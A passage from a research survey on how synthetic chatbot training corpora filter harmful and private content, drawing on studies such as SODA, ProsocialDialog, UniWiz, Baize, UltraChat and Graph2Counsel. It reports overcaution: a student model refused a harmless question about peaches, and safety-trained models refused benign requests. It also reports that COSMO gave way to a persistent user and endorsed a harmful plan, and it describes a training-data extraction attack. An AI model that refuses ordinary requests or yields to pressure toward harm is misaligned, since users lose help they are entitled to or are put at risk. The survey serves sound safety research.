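The filter is also lenient, since Kim and colleagues discarded dialogues that needed intervention but kept those that only needed caution, unless they failed another check. The corpus could therefore still include a conversation in which one friend helps another plan a cruel but legal trick.

### What the filters missed

Kim and colleagues warn that their filters may have missed some harmful content, and later researchers found examples. Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *SODA-EVAL*, read 100 SODA dialogues and saw no antisocial behavior, so they left it out of their list of possible faults. They then had GPT-4 assess 122,648 responses from 10,000 dialogues. GPT-4 labeled some faults "Other", and many of these were offensive or inappropriate responses. Antisocial responses made up less than 0.5% of the total.

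For a 2025 research competition, Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues had a person check these labels against a list of hazards that included violent crime, self-harm and hate (*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, 2025). They used the results to make a test set of 325 responses, about half of them unsafe, so the 10,000 dialogues contained at least 160 or so unsafe responses. At the same rate, all of SODA would contain about 24,000. This estimate is rough because the 10,000 were among the longest dialogues in SODA's test portion, and GPT-4 may have missed some unsafe responses.

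Newer classifiers could probably find many of these. The competition combined the SODA examples with a set of deliberate attacks on chatbots and translated both into several languages. The best entry would give an unsafe response from this collection a higher danger score than a safe one about 96% of the time. The rules limited entrants to open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so screening SODA again would take fairly little compute.

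### Random names

To reduce bias, Kim and colleagues also replaced every name in the dialogues with one drawn at random from the 10,000 most common names among applicants for US Social Security numbers from 1990 to 2021. Language models associate names with gender and ethnicity, so a teacher model might give most nurses women's names or most thieves names from one ethnic group. Random replacement removes this pattern and adds many names that a model would seldom choose. It may incidentally remove a real person's name, but it leaves other personal details in place.

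The replacement didn't change the pronouns. One printed sample is about a high school student called Yamir, whom the narrative refers to as "she". Mendonça and colleagues found that GPT-4 frequently reported such combinations as errors, though they point out that a name doesn't determine anyone's pronouns. Kim and colleagues note that even a list of 10,000 names favors common ones and may misrepresent marginalized groups.

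### What a student loses when emergencies are deleted

Chatbot users will have emergencies even if the training data include none. Suppose one of SODA's original dialogues has a man telling his roommate that he has swallowed too many pills, and the roommate calls an ambulance. A student model could learn something useful from this dialogue, but Canary would probably flag it because the label depends on the situation, not on how well the other speaker handles it. In ProsocialDialog, no conversation labeled as needing intervention returned to "casual", because the workers' instructions said that a chatbot's replies could not resolve such a situation.

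A student model trained only on the remaining dialogues gets few examples of good responses to emergencies. It may still respond well because of its earlier training, but small models are less likely to.

Kim and colleagues partly made up for this by adding ProsocialDialog to SODA when they trained their own student model, COSMO. They added it because conversational models often agree with toxic or unethical statements. COSMO's training data therefore included some emergencies, but with responses written by people.

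### ProsocialDialog: a model misbehaves and people answer

ProsocialDialog keeps troubling remarks and pairs them with constructive replies. GPT-3 wrote the remarks and crowdworkers wrote the replies, so the workers did not have to invent abusive content. This approach also made use of a weakness in GPT-3, which readily continued any bad behavior in its prompt.

The opening situations came from existing collections of bad behavior and biased remarks, including material from Reddit and an advice column. GPT-3 drafted three turns: a troubling statement, a question about it, and a further troubling reply. A worker then chose or wrote a rule of thumb and based an answer on it. GPT-3 responded, another worker answered, and the conversation ended after at most six turns. Workers were supposed to show empathy and suggest something better rather than just criticize. The designers also preferred asking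 a question before objecting, which MIRACLE's rules would have prevented.

In one dialogue, someone wants to pull a fire alarm as a prank. The other speaker says that would be mean, then explains that it is a crime and that people who hear too many false alarms may ignore a real one.

The researchers used these dialogues and several datasets of casual conversation to train Prost, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Human judges compared its answers with GPT-3's on 400 test conversations, and preferred Prost's in 75.2% of comparisons and GPT-3's in 10.7%. They also preferred Prost's answers to those of a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, by 59.1% to 20.2%. These comparisons favored Prost because it had been trained on similar conversations. A fairer test used offensive comments from Reddit. GPT-3's replies agreed with 18.6% of the comments and disagreed with 11.2%, while Prost's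 agreed with 4.6% and disagreed with 38.7%.

An automatic classifier nevertheless rated 19.3% of Prost's replies to these comments as offensive, compared with 6.0% for a variant of Prost that disagreed much less often. Kim and colleagues suspect that the classifier was reacting to objections such as "It's not right to think gays are animals", which repeat the offensive idea to reject it. If they are right, a toxicity filter would delete some of the best answers in ProsocialDialog.

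All 212 workers lived in the United States or Canada, and most of those who answered a survey were white and liberal-leaning. People elsewhere may find some of the rules of thumb odd or wrong.

Kim and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained on ProsocialDialog alone could become too negative. Das and Srihari (2024), in *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*, found that even models given further training on casual conversations about feelings missed some subtle dangers and sometimes responded inappropriately to innocent remarks, though they handled obvious misconduct well. A classifier rated 34.9% of one small model's replies to casual conversation as at least possibly needing caution.

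As a remedy, Das and Srihari deliberately generated antisocial replies and trained the model to rank them below good ones. With this and several other changes, the share of doubtful replies fell to 13.7%. Without the antisocial examples it was 22.5%, so these examples apparently helped the model learn what to avoid. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the classifier that graded the replies had also helped to select them.

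### UniWiz: the same model writes both sides

*UNIWIZ* (Das and Srihari, 2024) includes a conversation in which a user with bad intentions keeps arguing with COSMO. COSMO objects at first, but its arguments get weaker, and it eventually endorses the harmful plan. ProsocialDialog's conversations are short, so they gave COSMO few training examples of continued objection to a persistent user.

Das and Srihari had Claude 2.1, a commercial model from Anthropic, write longer arguments as self-chat. Each prompt combined a troubling statement from ProsocialDialog with a bad intention based on the knowledge graph that SODA used. The imaginary user had to keep defending the statement while the imaginary assistant kept answering with safe counterarguments. About 4,350 dialogues remained after Das and Srihari discarded the cases in which Claude refused to write one.

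They then had Claude continue each of these in about five ways, using facts related to the subject. Quality checks left 17,638 conversations, averaging 17.3 turns. Many of them begin with the same argument, so the corpus is less varied than its size suggests.

Models trained on UniWiz improved modestly. Das and Srihari fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B, an open model, on UniWiz and another on ProsocialDialog plus a set of factual dialogues. Claude 2.1 compared the two models' answers to 300 safety prompts and preferred the UniWiz model's 57% of the time. Claude had also written that model's training data, so it may have preferred those answers because they resembled its own style. The developer's own chat version of Mistral 7B scored higher than the best UniWiz model, which had received additional training on ranked answers.

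The best UniWiz student model could also be unhelpfully cautious. When asked which US state produces the most peaches, it responded that as an AI it had no factual reply. Das and Srihari consider this better than a confident mistake, which a rival model produced. But training on thousands of refusals and objections may teach a model to decline questions that are merely difficult.

### Deleting compared with answering

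A researcher could test this directly by training two student models on the same raw dialogues, with the emergencies deleted for one and good answers added for the other. The dialogues that SODA's filters removed would suit this test. The closest recent experiments use web text from pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that removing all unsafe text discards valuable information. They had a model rewrite harmful web pages with explanations and context. One page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues where a user makes a dangerous request and an assistant politely refuses, gives a reason and, where possible, suggests an alternative. Together with filtering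 and tags marking unsafe passages, these measures reduced the success rate of attacks on a small model from 38.8% to 8.4%, though the model also refused harmless requests somewhat more often. The combined figure doesn't show how much the refusal dialogues contributed.

Whether deletion works seems to depend on the kind of harm. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological weapons kept models from acquiring that knowledge and made it hard to add later. But filtering doesn't seem to give the same lasting protection against toxic language or attempts to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues suggest this may be because a model needs some understanding of harmful behavior to resist it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise calls filtering effective against "some undesired capabilities".

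For dialogue corpora, this argument supports deleting conversations whose content is itself dangerous, such as working instructions for a weapon. It gives less support for deleting conversations about suicide, abuse or prejudice, because users will bring up these topics anyway and a student model needs to handle them well.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal information out of the pretraining data. The developers then trained one teacher model for safety, using data about the principles the model should follow, and another for general ability, and distilled both into the final model.

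## Baize and UltraChat: relying on the chatbot's own training to keep data clean

SODA used two classifiers to delete harmful dialogues, and MIRACLE asked ChatGPT to be ethical. The papers on Baize and UltraChat, two popular corpora from 2023, mention neither step when describing how the data was collected. Both corpora consist of self-chat, in which one model, or two copies of it, writes both the user's and the assistant's turns. The model was ChatGPT, and the main protection against harmful content was the training OpenAI had already given it to decline harmful requests and stay polite.

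### Baize: one call for a whole conversation

In *Baize*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) set out to build a chat model that researchers could run on a single graphics card. They took about 55,000 seed questions from Quora, a general question-and-answer site, and about as many from Stack Overflow, a similar site for programmers. For each question, one call to ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) returned a complete transcript.

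The template describes a conversation between a human and an AI assistant about the seed question. The human asks related questions and stops when they have no more, and the assistant tries not to ask questions. The template ends with an exchange of greetings, and ChatGPT continues from there. The template contains no instruction to keep the content harmless or ethical. When the seed was a question about a broken Google Play Store account, the imaginary user asked how to clear the app's cache, whether this would delete anything, and what to do if it didn't work.

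This produced 111,500 dialogues for about $100, or less than a tenth of a cent each, compared with about two cents for a SODA dialogue. Xu and colleagues also generated 47,000 dialogues from medical questions to train a healthcare version of their model.

The drawback of the low price was that ChatGPT wrote shorter answers in these transcripts than it gives when asked one question at a time. But generating one turn at a time costs more, because every call has to include the conversation so far. For a conversation of eight 200-token messages, the calls would resend 5,600 tokens of earlier text. For a later version, Baize v1.5, Xu and colleagues generated only the assistant's side this way, using a second ChatGPT instance to write new answers one by one to replace the originals. The new answers were about four times as long for Quora questions and twice as long for Stack Overflow questions.

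### UltraChat: two instances taking turns

*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced UltraChat, a corpus of 1,468,352 dialogues. Two ChatGPT instances generated each turn separately, one playing the user and the other answering. The dialogues average 1,467 tokens, about five times the length of Baize's.

ChatGPT also wrote the users' opening requests. Some are questions about 30 broad topics, such as food and travel, or about the 10,000 people, places and things that appear most often in Wikipedia articles. Others ask for a piece of writing, such as a poem or a job application. For the rest, Ding and colleagues took 100,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages, and had ChatGPT write five instructions for each, such as a request to summarize or translate it.

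When the instance playing the user received only the conversation so far, it tended to behave like an assistant. After a list of coffee tips, for example, it might offer more tips instead of asking a question. Ding and colleagues call this "role exchange" in their preprint and "role confounding" in the published paper. It probably happens because OpenAI trained ChatGPT to answer users rather than imitate them.

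As a remedy, Ding and colleagues told the model to adopt various user personalities. For writing tasks, they also kept reminding it that the conversation was meant to produce and improve a text. Personas can make ChatGPT more toxic, as the MIRACLE section explained, but an ordinary user's personality is a much milder role than "a bad person". The personas also apply only to the user's turns, and Ding and colleagues trained their student model, UltraLM, to predict only the assistant's turns.

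The preprint compares the two methods using the same opening question about the benefits and risks of coffee. When ChatGPT wrote the whole dialogue at once, the assistant answered in a short paragraph, and the user asked how much coffee counts as moderate. In the UltraChat version, the assistant listed five benefits, five risks and seven tips. The user then said they loved their morning coffee but sometimes felt jittery, which is closer to how a real person might continue.

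Ding and colleagues think whole transcripts are less informative because they don't benefit from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind people prefer. This training taught ChatGPT to answer a user, which is not quite the same task as writing a script about an assistant. If Ding and colleagues are right, the difference could also affect safety, because ChatGPT might write advice for a scripted assistant that it would refuse to give a user directly. Generating dialogues from the same harmful seeds with both methods would show whether this happens.

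### The filtering that each team describes

Xu and colleagues describe no toxicity filter for Baize's data. They explain that Baize learns to avoid unwanted behavior by imitating ChatGPT. They also give the finished model a standing prompt that tells it to decline "unethical, controversial, or sensitive issues". They warn that anyone who changes this prompt could remove the protection, and that Baize may still produce toxic language and stereotypes.

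Ding and colleagues say they filtered UltraChat's dialogues for quality. The only content rule they specify was to remove polite phrases such as "Thank you" from the user's turns, along with the assistant's "You're welcome", because real users are seldom so polite. In their Ethics Statement, they refer to "extensive filtering operations" and warn that biased statements may remain, but don't name a toxicity classifier.

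Both teams paid some attention to privacy. Xu and colleagues preferred self-chat partly because conversations people share online may contain sensitive details. Ding and colleagues avoided human queries altogether. Private details could still enter through the seeds, because UltraChat's C4 passages come from real web pages and Baize's seeds are questions that real people asked.

Gaps in filtering can affect people who have never heard of the corpus. Falcon-40B-instruct, the highest-ranked open model on a well-known leaderboard in June 2023, was trained partly on Baize's data.

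### What a perfect harmlessness score means

Ding and colleagues had two trained annotators read each dialogue in a sample of 500 from UltraChat. The annotators spent about ten minutes per dialogue and scored every assistant answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The average harmlessness score was 1.000 in all three parts of the corpus.

This is good evidence that harmful answers are uncommon in UltraChat, but it can't show that there are none. If the 500 dialogues were a random sample and none was harmful, the true rate is probably below 0.6%, but 0.6% of UltraChat would still be about 8,800 dialogues. The annotators also disagreed fairly often. Their agreement across all the criteria was only 0.358, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They may have agreed much more about harmlessness than about criteria such as honesty, which can require expert knowledge to judge.

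The high score is probably due in large part to the choice of subjects, as well as to ChatGPT's good behavior. A model is unlikely to write anything harmful when asked for a recipe or a summary. Choosing harmless subjects is a sensible way to keep a corpus clean, but it leaves the student model with few dangerous requests to train on, and so few examples of how to refuse them.

UltraChat's simulated users are probably also much better behaved than the real users in WildChat, so a student model trained on UltraChat gets few examples of users who are angry or abusive, or who keep asking after a refusal.

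### How the teacher's training works as a filter

If one of Baize's seeds asked how to take revenge on a former partner, ChatGPT might refuse to write the conversation. A parser would normally discard that reply because it would lack speaker labels, which would keep the refusal out of the dataset. ChatGPT might instead write a conversation in which the assistant advises against revenge, which would give the student a useful example. But if it wrote one in which the assistant helped, Baize's pipeline has no later step designed to catch it.

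Like MIRACLE's ethical instruction, relying on the chatbot's own training requires almost nothing extra and can keep the chatbot from producing harmful text, including politely worded instructions for poisoning someone.

The main weakness is that the same model writes and filters the dialogues. If ChatGPT fails to detect a harmful answer, nothing else in the pipeline checks for it. A separate classifier also makes mistakes, but probably different ones. A corpus builder also can't adjust the strictness of ChatGPT's refusals as easily as a classifier's threshold, and OpenAI can change the model at any time.

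### Do students inherit the teacher's manners?

Xu and colleagues give two examples of Baize refusing unethical requests. One person asked what poison to use on a neighbor's dog. Alpaca-13B, a model trained on answers from an earlier version of GPT-3.5, named one. Baize v1 replied that it couldn't give advice on harming animals, and Baize v2 suggested talking to the neighbor or having the dog trained. The other person asked what to do with a stolen iPhone. Alpaca recommended selling it, while Baize told the person to return it.

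Xu and colleagues used the first examples they tried, so they didn't select flattering ones, but two requests are far too few to measure how often a model refuses. The examples also don't show whether Baize had learned to refuse from ChatGPT's dialogues or was following the rule in its standing prompt. Xu and colleagues could have separated these explanations by sending Baize a few hundred harmful requests with and without the prompt.

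Ding and colleagues compared UltraLM with WizardLM, a rival open model, on a test set covering 29 task categories, using GPT-4 as the judge. UltraLM's biggest lead was in the "toxicity" category, where it scored about 30% higher. This suggests that it handled such requests fairly well, but the score doesn't show how often it refused them.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested inheritance more directly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta with no safety training, on up to 150 million tokens of material containing ChatGPT's answers. This included about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a dataset comparing ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat platform Discord.

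They then gave the models text fragments from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection designed to test whether a model will continue a text in a toxic way, and scored the continuations with Perspective. The students were less toxic than the original LLaMA, and their toxicity fell further as training data increased. Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the students learning to abstain as ChatGPT does.

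The paper presents these results as a graph, without exact figures. A score of 1 would mean no toxicity. The graph's scale runs from 0.84 to 0.92, so the improvement was at most about 0.08. LLaMA's average was already fairly good, because most of the fragments don't provoke a toxic continuation from most models.

The result supports the idea behind Baize and UltraChat, but with some important qualifications:

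- The training data came mostly from real users, who sometimes make outrageous requests. Self-chat about programming or recipes probably contains far fewer refusals to learn from.
- Continuing a fragment of text is different from answering a request for help with something dangerous. A student could avoid insults and still explain how to poison a dog.
- There was no comparison with a student trained on polite answers written by people. Any training on calm, helpful answers might have reduced toxicity, whether or not they came from a model trained to refuse.

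*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* gives its toxicity result more prominence in the 2024 conference version than in the 2023 preprint. The preprint's abstract calls imitation "a false promise" and doesn't mention toxicity, while the conference abstract acknowledges that imitation can help a model follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs.

### Manners without judgment

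Most of Gudibande and colleagues' findings are less encouraging. The students learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the best-trained student did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 rated 98% of that student's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 57% of LLaMA's. Crowdworkers initially rated about 70% of the students' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

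The student models' knowledge didn't improve to match. On a test of factual questions, LLaMA-13B's accuracy fell from 20% to 15% after training on the mixed conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31%. In one example, the student model's explanation of a machine learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

A student may similarly learn the style of refusals without the substance. It can easily learn to open with an apology and mention the law, but it also has to recognize which requests are dangerous. If it mostly learns the wording, it may refuse a harmless question that contains the word "kill" and answer a dangerous one phrased in technical language. Gudibande and colleagues didn't test this, but the UniWiz model that declined to name the state producing the most peaches shows that a student can learn to refuse too readily.

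Targeted data may work better than a large general corpus. When Gudibande and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B on about 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT, its accuracy rose from 20% to 27%. They conclude that copying one specific behavior is much easier than copying ChatGPT as a whole. If this also applies to refusals, a few thousand well-chosen dangerous requests with good answers would probably teach a student model more about safety than another million conversations on harmless topics such as travel.

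### Later evidence

The later evidence is less direct. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) compares many models' answers to prompts designed to get around safety training. Perspective gave most models low toxicity scores, with no substantial difference between open and proprietary ones. Commercial chatbots are evidently no longer better at avoiding toxic language. But this doesn't show that open models learned to avoid it from commercial chatbots, because many of their developers do their own safety training.

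The student model's starting point also matters more than it did in 2023. The original LLaMA had not learned to refuse harmful requests, so training it on ChatGPT's polite answers could hardly make it less safe. Developers now often start with a model that already refuses such requests, and further training can weaken this even when the data look harmless. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* reports that a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning significantly changed how toxic several such models were. A corpus with no harmful content and no refusals might therefore make one student model behave better but another behave worse.

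### How refusals enter a corpus, and why some makers delete them

Only some refusals in a corpus have to do with safety. In UltraChat, ChatGPT often declined because it couldn't do what the simulated user wanted, such as compose a song, or because the answer wasn't in the passage provided. These refusals were honest but lowered the helpfulness scores, which averaged 0.893 for conversations about existing texts and at least 0.97 for the others. Chatbots also sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones.

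A corpus builder may have good reasons to remove some of these. A student model that can search the web shouldn't learn to reply that it has no internet access, and a company training a medical assistant won't want it to refuse every question about drugs. Stock phrases about being an AI model can also make a student repetitive. Other builders delete refusals because they object to OpenAI's choices about what a chatbot should discuss, or because they want a model that will answer anything.

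The easiest way to do this is to search for common phrases of apology and delete every conversation that contains one. This removes justified refusals, such as declining to help poison a dog, along with unnecessary ones, such as declining to discuss dog food. A toxicity classifier might rate the remaining corpus as cleaner, since it would contain fewer conversations about violence and crime, but the corpus would also have lost most of the examples that teach a student model to decline. A more careful developer could have people or a guard model check whether each refusal was justified, and replace the unjustified ones with useful answers.

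### Reliance on the teacher in 2025 and 2026

Some recent projects still rely heavily on the teacher model to keep out harmful content. The LLM-jp-4 judge did not score harm, so an accurate, well-written answer to a dangerous question could receive full marks unless the teacher refused to write it or a separate safety check removed it. Multi-SFT used open models as teachers, and their safety training varies more than that of commercial chatbots.

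Other developers, such as Maini and colleagues and the Beam team, plan what the student should learn about safety instead of hoping that enough refusals will turn up. A few examples can't show which approach is more common. Anyone who plans to rely on a teacher can test it first by giving it a few hundred harmful seeds and reading what it writes before generating a million dialogues.

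## Insurance calls and counselling sessions: human review for unsafe and private content

The makers of SODA, Baize and UltraChat generated far more dialogues than people could read, and MIRACLE's three annotators reviewed only the validation data. In a small corpus, people can work on every conversation. Lu, Haduong and colleagues (2023), in *Does Collaborative Human-LM Dialogue Generation Help Information Extraction from Human Dialogues?*, did this for calls in which drivers report a car accident to their insurer. (Bo-Ru Lu, who co-led this project, is not the Lu of MIRACLE.)

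DIALGEN is a method for producing synthetic insurance calls, in which a person and ChatGPT write each call together. Its developers had transcripts of 34 real calls, which they could not publish for privacy reasons. They wanted to train a model to pick out facts such as injuries and damaged car parts, but had set aside only seven of the real calls for training.

### How the reviewer and the model take turns

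1. A program draws facts at random from a list that experts wrote, such as a neck injury to the caller. ChatGPT turns them into a short story about an accident.
2. ChatGPT writes the next part of the call from the story, the facts, the conversation so far and a personality for the caller, such as impatient or evasive.
3. The reviewer checks that the new part makes sense, agrees with what the speakers have already said, includes the required facts and has the right tone.
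4. The reviewer edits or deletes turns, or has ChatGPT rewrite them with an instruction such as "Have the caller correct earlier incorrect information".
5. The reviewer labels each fact in the text. If it differs from an earlier one, the reviewer marks whether it replaces the old fact or adds to it.
6. The reviewer asks for the next part or accepts the ending.

The reviewers were students who earned $18.69 an hour. They had an hour's training and then received feedback on their first three to five dialogues. In two months they completed 235 calls, averaging 46 turns each. A call took an average of eight rounds and nine rewrite requests. The reviewers apparently edited 58% of the turns and deleted 20% of those ChatGPT generated.

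The paper doesn't report how long each call took, but at one hour per call, the corpus would have cost about $4,400 in wages. Writing all 1.5 million SODA dialogues this way would have cost about $28 million, whereas generating them cost about two cents each. The expense can be worthwhile for a small, specialized corpus. Adding the synthetic calls to the seven real ones raised the extraction model's score on real calls from 36.1 to 45.3 out of 100.

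The reviewers seem to have caught mostly ordinary writing problems. Lu and colleagues list the 15 rewriting instructions that reviewers used at least ten times. Most are requests for things like more detail about the accident or shorter turns. Two are requests for more personal information, such as the caller's home address, and none is about harmful content. The researchers measured agreement on the labelled facts, where three annotators' labels matched with an F1 score of 78.5%, but how many harmful or private passages the reviewers removed, if any, is unknown. The reviewers also helped write the calls, so they were not independent judges of them.

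### How real people's details get into invented calls

An insurance call needs a name, an address and a policy number, so deleting all personal details would ruin the corpus. DIALGEN used made-up details generated by Faker, a software package.

A randomly generated name may belong to a real person, and Lu and colleagues warn that the model may add personal details it associates with that name. If Faker produced the name of a real dentist in Ohio, for example, ChatGPT might mention the dentist's actual practice. The researchers therefore replaced each name with another random one of the same gender before publishing the calls. This would remove the dentist's name but leave any address of the practice in the text. The extraction model did almost as well on the renamed calls, scoring 76.2 instead of 76.9. SODA's name replacement could have a similar privacy benefit, although its purpose was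 to reduce bias.

The risk is real because language models memorize some of their training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that $200 worth of queries to gpt-3.5-turbo yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages copied word for word from its training data. These included personal information about dozens of people, such as an email signature with contact details. The model is now obsolete, but it generated several of the corpora in earlier sections.

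Those queries were a deliberate attack. Before the researchers found an attack that worked, they generated 50 million tokens with less effective prompts, and only 0.02% of those tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens that also appeared on the web. At that rate, UltraChat's roughly 2.2 billion tokens would include about 430,000 copied tokens, or at most 8,600 such passages. This is a rough guess, since the researchers' prompts did not ask for dialogue. Much of the copied text would probably be harmless, such as copyright notices and lists of countries.

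Private content can enter a corpus more directly through its seeds. Some counselling corpora start from real records. In PsyDial, a Chinese corpus, the counsellor's turns are real and a model rewrites only the client's. This removes the client's words, but counsellors often repeat what a client has told them, so a reply such as "So your brother moved back in after the trial" could still reveal a lot about the client.

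The third route is through the reviewers. Lu and colleagues point out that a domain expert may have access to real, private data and leak some of it unintentionally. For example, a claims handler trying to write a realistic accident might describe a real one from last week. Using student reviewers probably reduced this risk, though students know less about what a real call sounds like.

### Searching for personal information

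Software can find some personal information by its form. Simple patterns match phone numbers and most email addresses, but names and unusual spellings are harder to find. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* used both patterns and a language model to label personal information in 15,000 of ChatGPT's outputs. The language model helped find malformed addresses and phone numbers.

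Tools that detect and remove personal details miss some of them, as happened with WildChat, and they can't remove facts that a model can infer from the rest of the text. Even a low miss rate can leave many details in a large corpus. A detector that finds 95% of 10,000 real phone numbers leaves 500 in the text.

A detector can't easily distinguish a real address from one made up for an invented dialogue, so it would flag almost every DIALGEN call. A project could save every detail that Faker supplies and flag only details that aren't on that list. Reviewers could then concentrate on what ChatGPT or a colleague had added.

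The extraction researchers searched nine terabytes of web text to identify copied passages. A long match is good evidence that the model memorized the passage, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what the training data contained.

### From clinic transcripts to invented clients

Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *Graph2Counsel*, used real therapy sessions as seeds but removed most of their content first. The 76 sessions came from six people with anxiety and depression at the University of Toledo's psychology clinic. The clients had given informed consent for research use of their data, and the university's review board had approved the collection. The procedure was as follows:

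1. The researchers removed identifying details from the transcripts by hand.
2. They represented each session as a graph of psychological processes. An arrow from "fear of judgment" to "overthinking", for example, means that the first tends to trigger the second.
3. A language model running on their own computers listed the techniques the counsellor had used, such as setting goals.
4. Clinical experts read every graph to check that nothing in it could identify a client.
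5. GPT-4o invented ten clients for each graph and wrote a session for each client, using the graph and the techniques.

This produced 760 sessions. One process, difficulty adapting to new roles, became a chef's struggle with a new restaurant in one profile and a widowed father's struggle to balance work and family in another.

Using graphs protects clients much better than sending a transcript to GPT-4o, because the graphs leave out names, places and events. But the graphs average 11 processes and 58 links, and a therapist who knew a client well might still recognize an unusual combination. Expert reading is also a weaker test of privacy than having someone try to match the graphs to the clients. The method also limits variety, since all 760 sessions share the psychological patterns of only six people.

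### What clinicians count as unsafe

In counselling, a calm and friendly answer can do serious harm. Mandal and colleagues compared four small models, each trained on a different counselling corpus, and all four received a perfect toxicity score. But when given questions designed to provoke particular mistakes, one model failed 12 of the 20 questions about symptoms and 10 of the 20 about unsupported assumptions.

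That model was trained on an earlier corpus whose creators had asked clinicians about safety. *MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) divides the counsellor's work among several agents. Five of them each draft a reply using one technique, such as asking a question or normalizing the client's feelings. Another agent, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, chooses which techniques to use, and a final one combines the drafts. The open model Llama 3 8B does most of the writing.

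Seven clinical psychologists, licensed by the Rehabilitation Council of India, compared 50 MAGneT sessions with 50 from a simpler method, without knowing which was which. They also compared 50 pairs of sessions from student models. Two psychologists judged each pair independently on nine aspects and could declare a tie. For safety, they judged which dialogue better respected the client's thoughts and emotions.

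Exact safety results are available for the 17 pairs in which the client had a negative attitude. MAGneT won 27 of the 34 judgments, lost two and tied five. Agreement on safety across the 50 original pairs was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.786, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a session can win merely because the other is worse, so these results don't show what share of the sessions was unsafe.

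Four licensed American clinical psychologists estimated the share of unsafe sessions in *Graph2Counsel*. All four also co-wrote the paper, which may have influenced their judgments. The researchers matched 100 Graph2Counsel sessions with sessions on similar problems from three other corpora, and two experts ranked the sessions in each set on four qualities, including authenticity and the counsellor's competence. They also marked a session as unsafe if the counsellor used harmful, dismissive or judgmental language.

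| Corpus | Share marked unsafe | Implied number of marks, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | 3.0% | 6 |
| MAGneT | 1.0% | 2 |
| SQPsychConv | 1.0% | 2 |
| Graph2Counsel | 0.5% | 1 |

Each corpus had only 100 sessions, so a share of 0.5% makes sense only if the percentages count individual ratings. Graph2Counsel's lead over MAGneT on safety is therefore a single rating. The gap was much larger on the ranked qualities, where MAGneT finished last almost every time, even though the psychologists in its own evaluation had strongly preferred it to the simpler method.

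The experts' agreement on the rankings was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For safety, Mandal and colleagues report simple consensus of 91%, because unsafe sessions were too rare for the usual measure to be reliable. Two experts who never marked a session unsafe would reach 100%. If the study's two experts disagreed on nine of the 100 sets, at least nine of the 11 unsafe marks came from those disagreements, so they agreed on at most one unsafe session.

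The definition of "unsafe" was also narrow. In a survey afterwards, the clinicians said that counsellors in the worst dialogues sometimes failed to check for suicidal thoughts or endorsed unhelpful behavior. A session in which a polite counsellor missed a hint of suicide could still count as safe, because the counsellor hadn't used dismissive language. To prevent this, Graph2Counsel's prompt tells the counsellor to follow up on signs such as hopelessness or weight loss. MIRACLE's rule against questions would have made such follow-up impossible.

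While generating about 1,000 Chinese counselling dialogues for *PsychēChat*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026) had one model predict how the client might react to each draft reply, including with silence or explosive anger. A second model judged whether the draft could make the situation worse and, if so, sent it back for revision. This can catch a harmful reply that contains no objectionable words, but it depends on how well the first model predicts the reactions of people in distress.

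Both of Mandal's teams warn that favorable ratings don't make a corpus safe for clinical use. The MAGneT paper advises against using its data to train models for real patients.

### What a clean sample can show

Suppose reviewers read *n* randomly chosen dialogues and find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of the corpus is harmful, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with it, set that chance to 5%:

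(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen dialogues and find none harmful, the upper limit on the harmful share *p*, with 95% confidence, is the value that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean dialogues, up to 1% of the corpus could still be harmful, which is about 15,000 dialogues in a corpus the size of SODA. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean dialogues.

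The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognize every harmful dialogue they read. If they recognize only half, the limit after 300 clean dialogues is 2%. The low agreement on unsafe counselling sessions suggests missed harmful dialogues are a serious concern.

Human reviewers in this field often check fewer than 300 dialogues. In *PSY-STEP* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026), three mental health professionals rated 130 of 6,425 generated counselling dialogues from one to five on six qualities. The average scores were all above 4.8, but the qualities did not include safety. If the professionals had also looked for harmful dialogues and found none, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harmful share would still have been 2.3%, or about 150 dialogues in the full set.

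If one of the 100 Graph2Counsel sessions was truly unsafe, the upper limit on the unsafe share of the whole corpus would rise to 4.7%, or about 35 of the 760 sessions.

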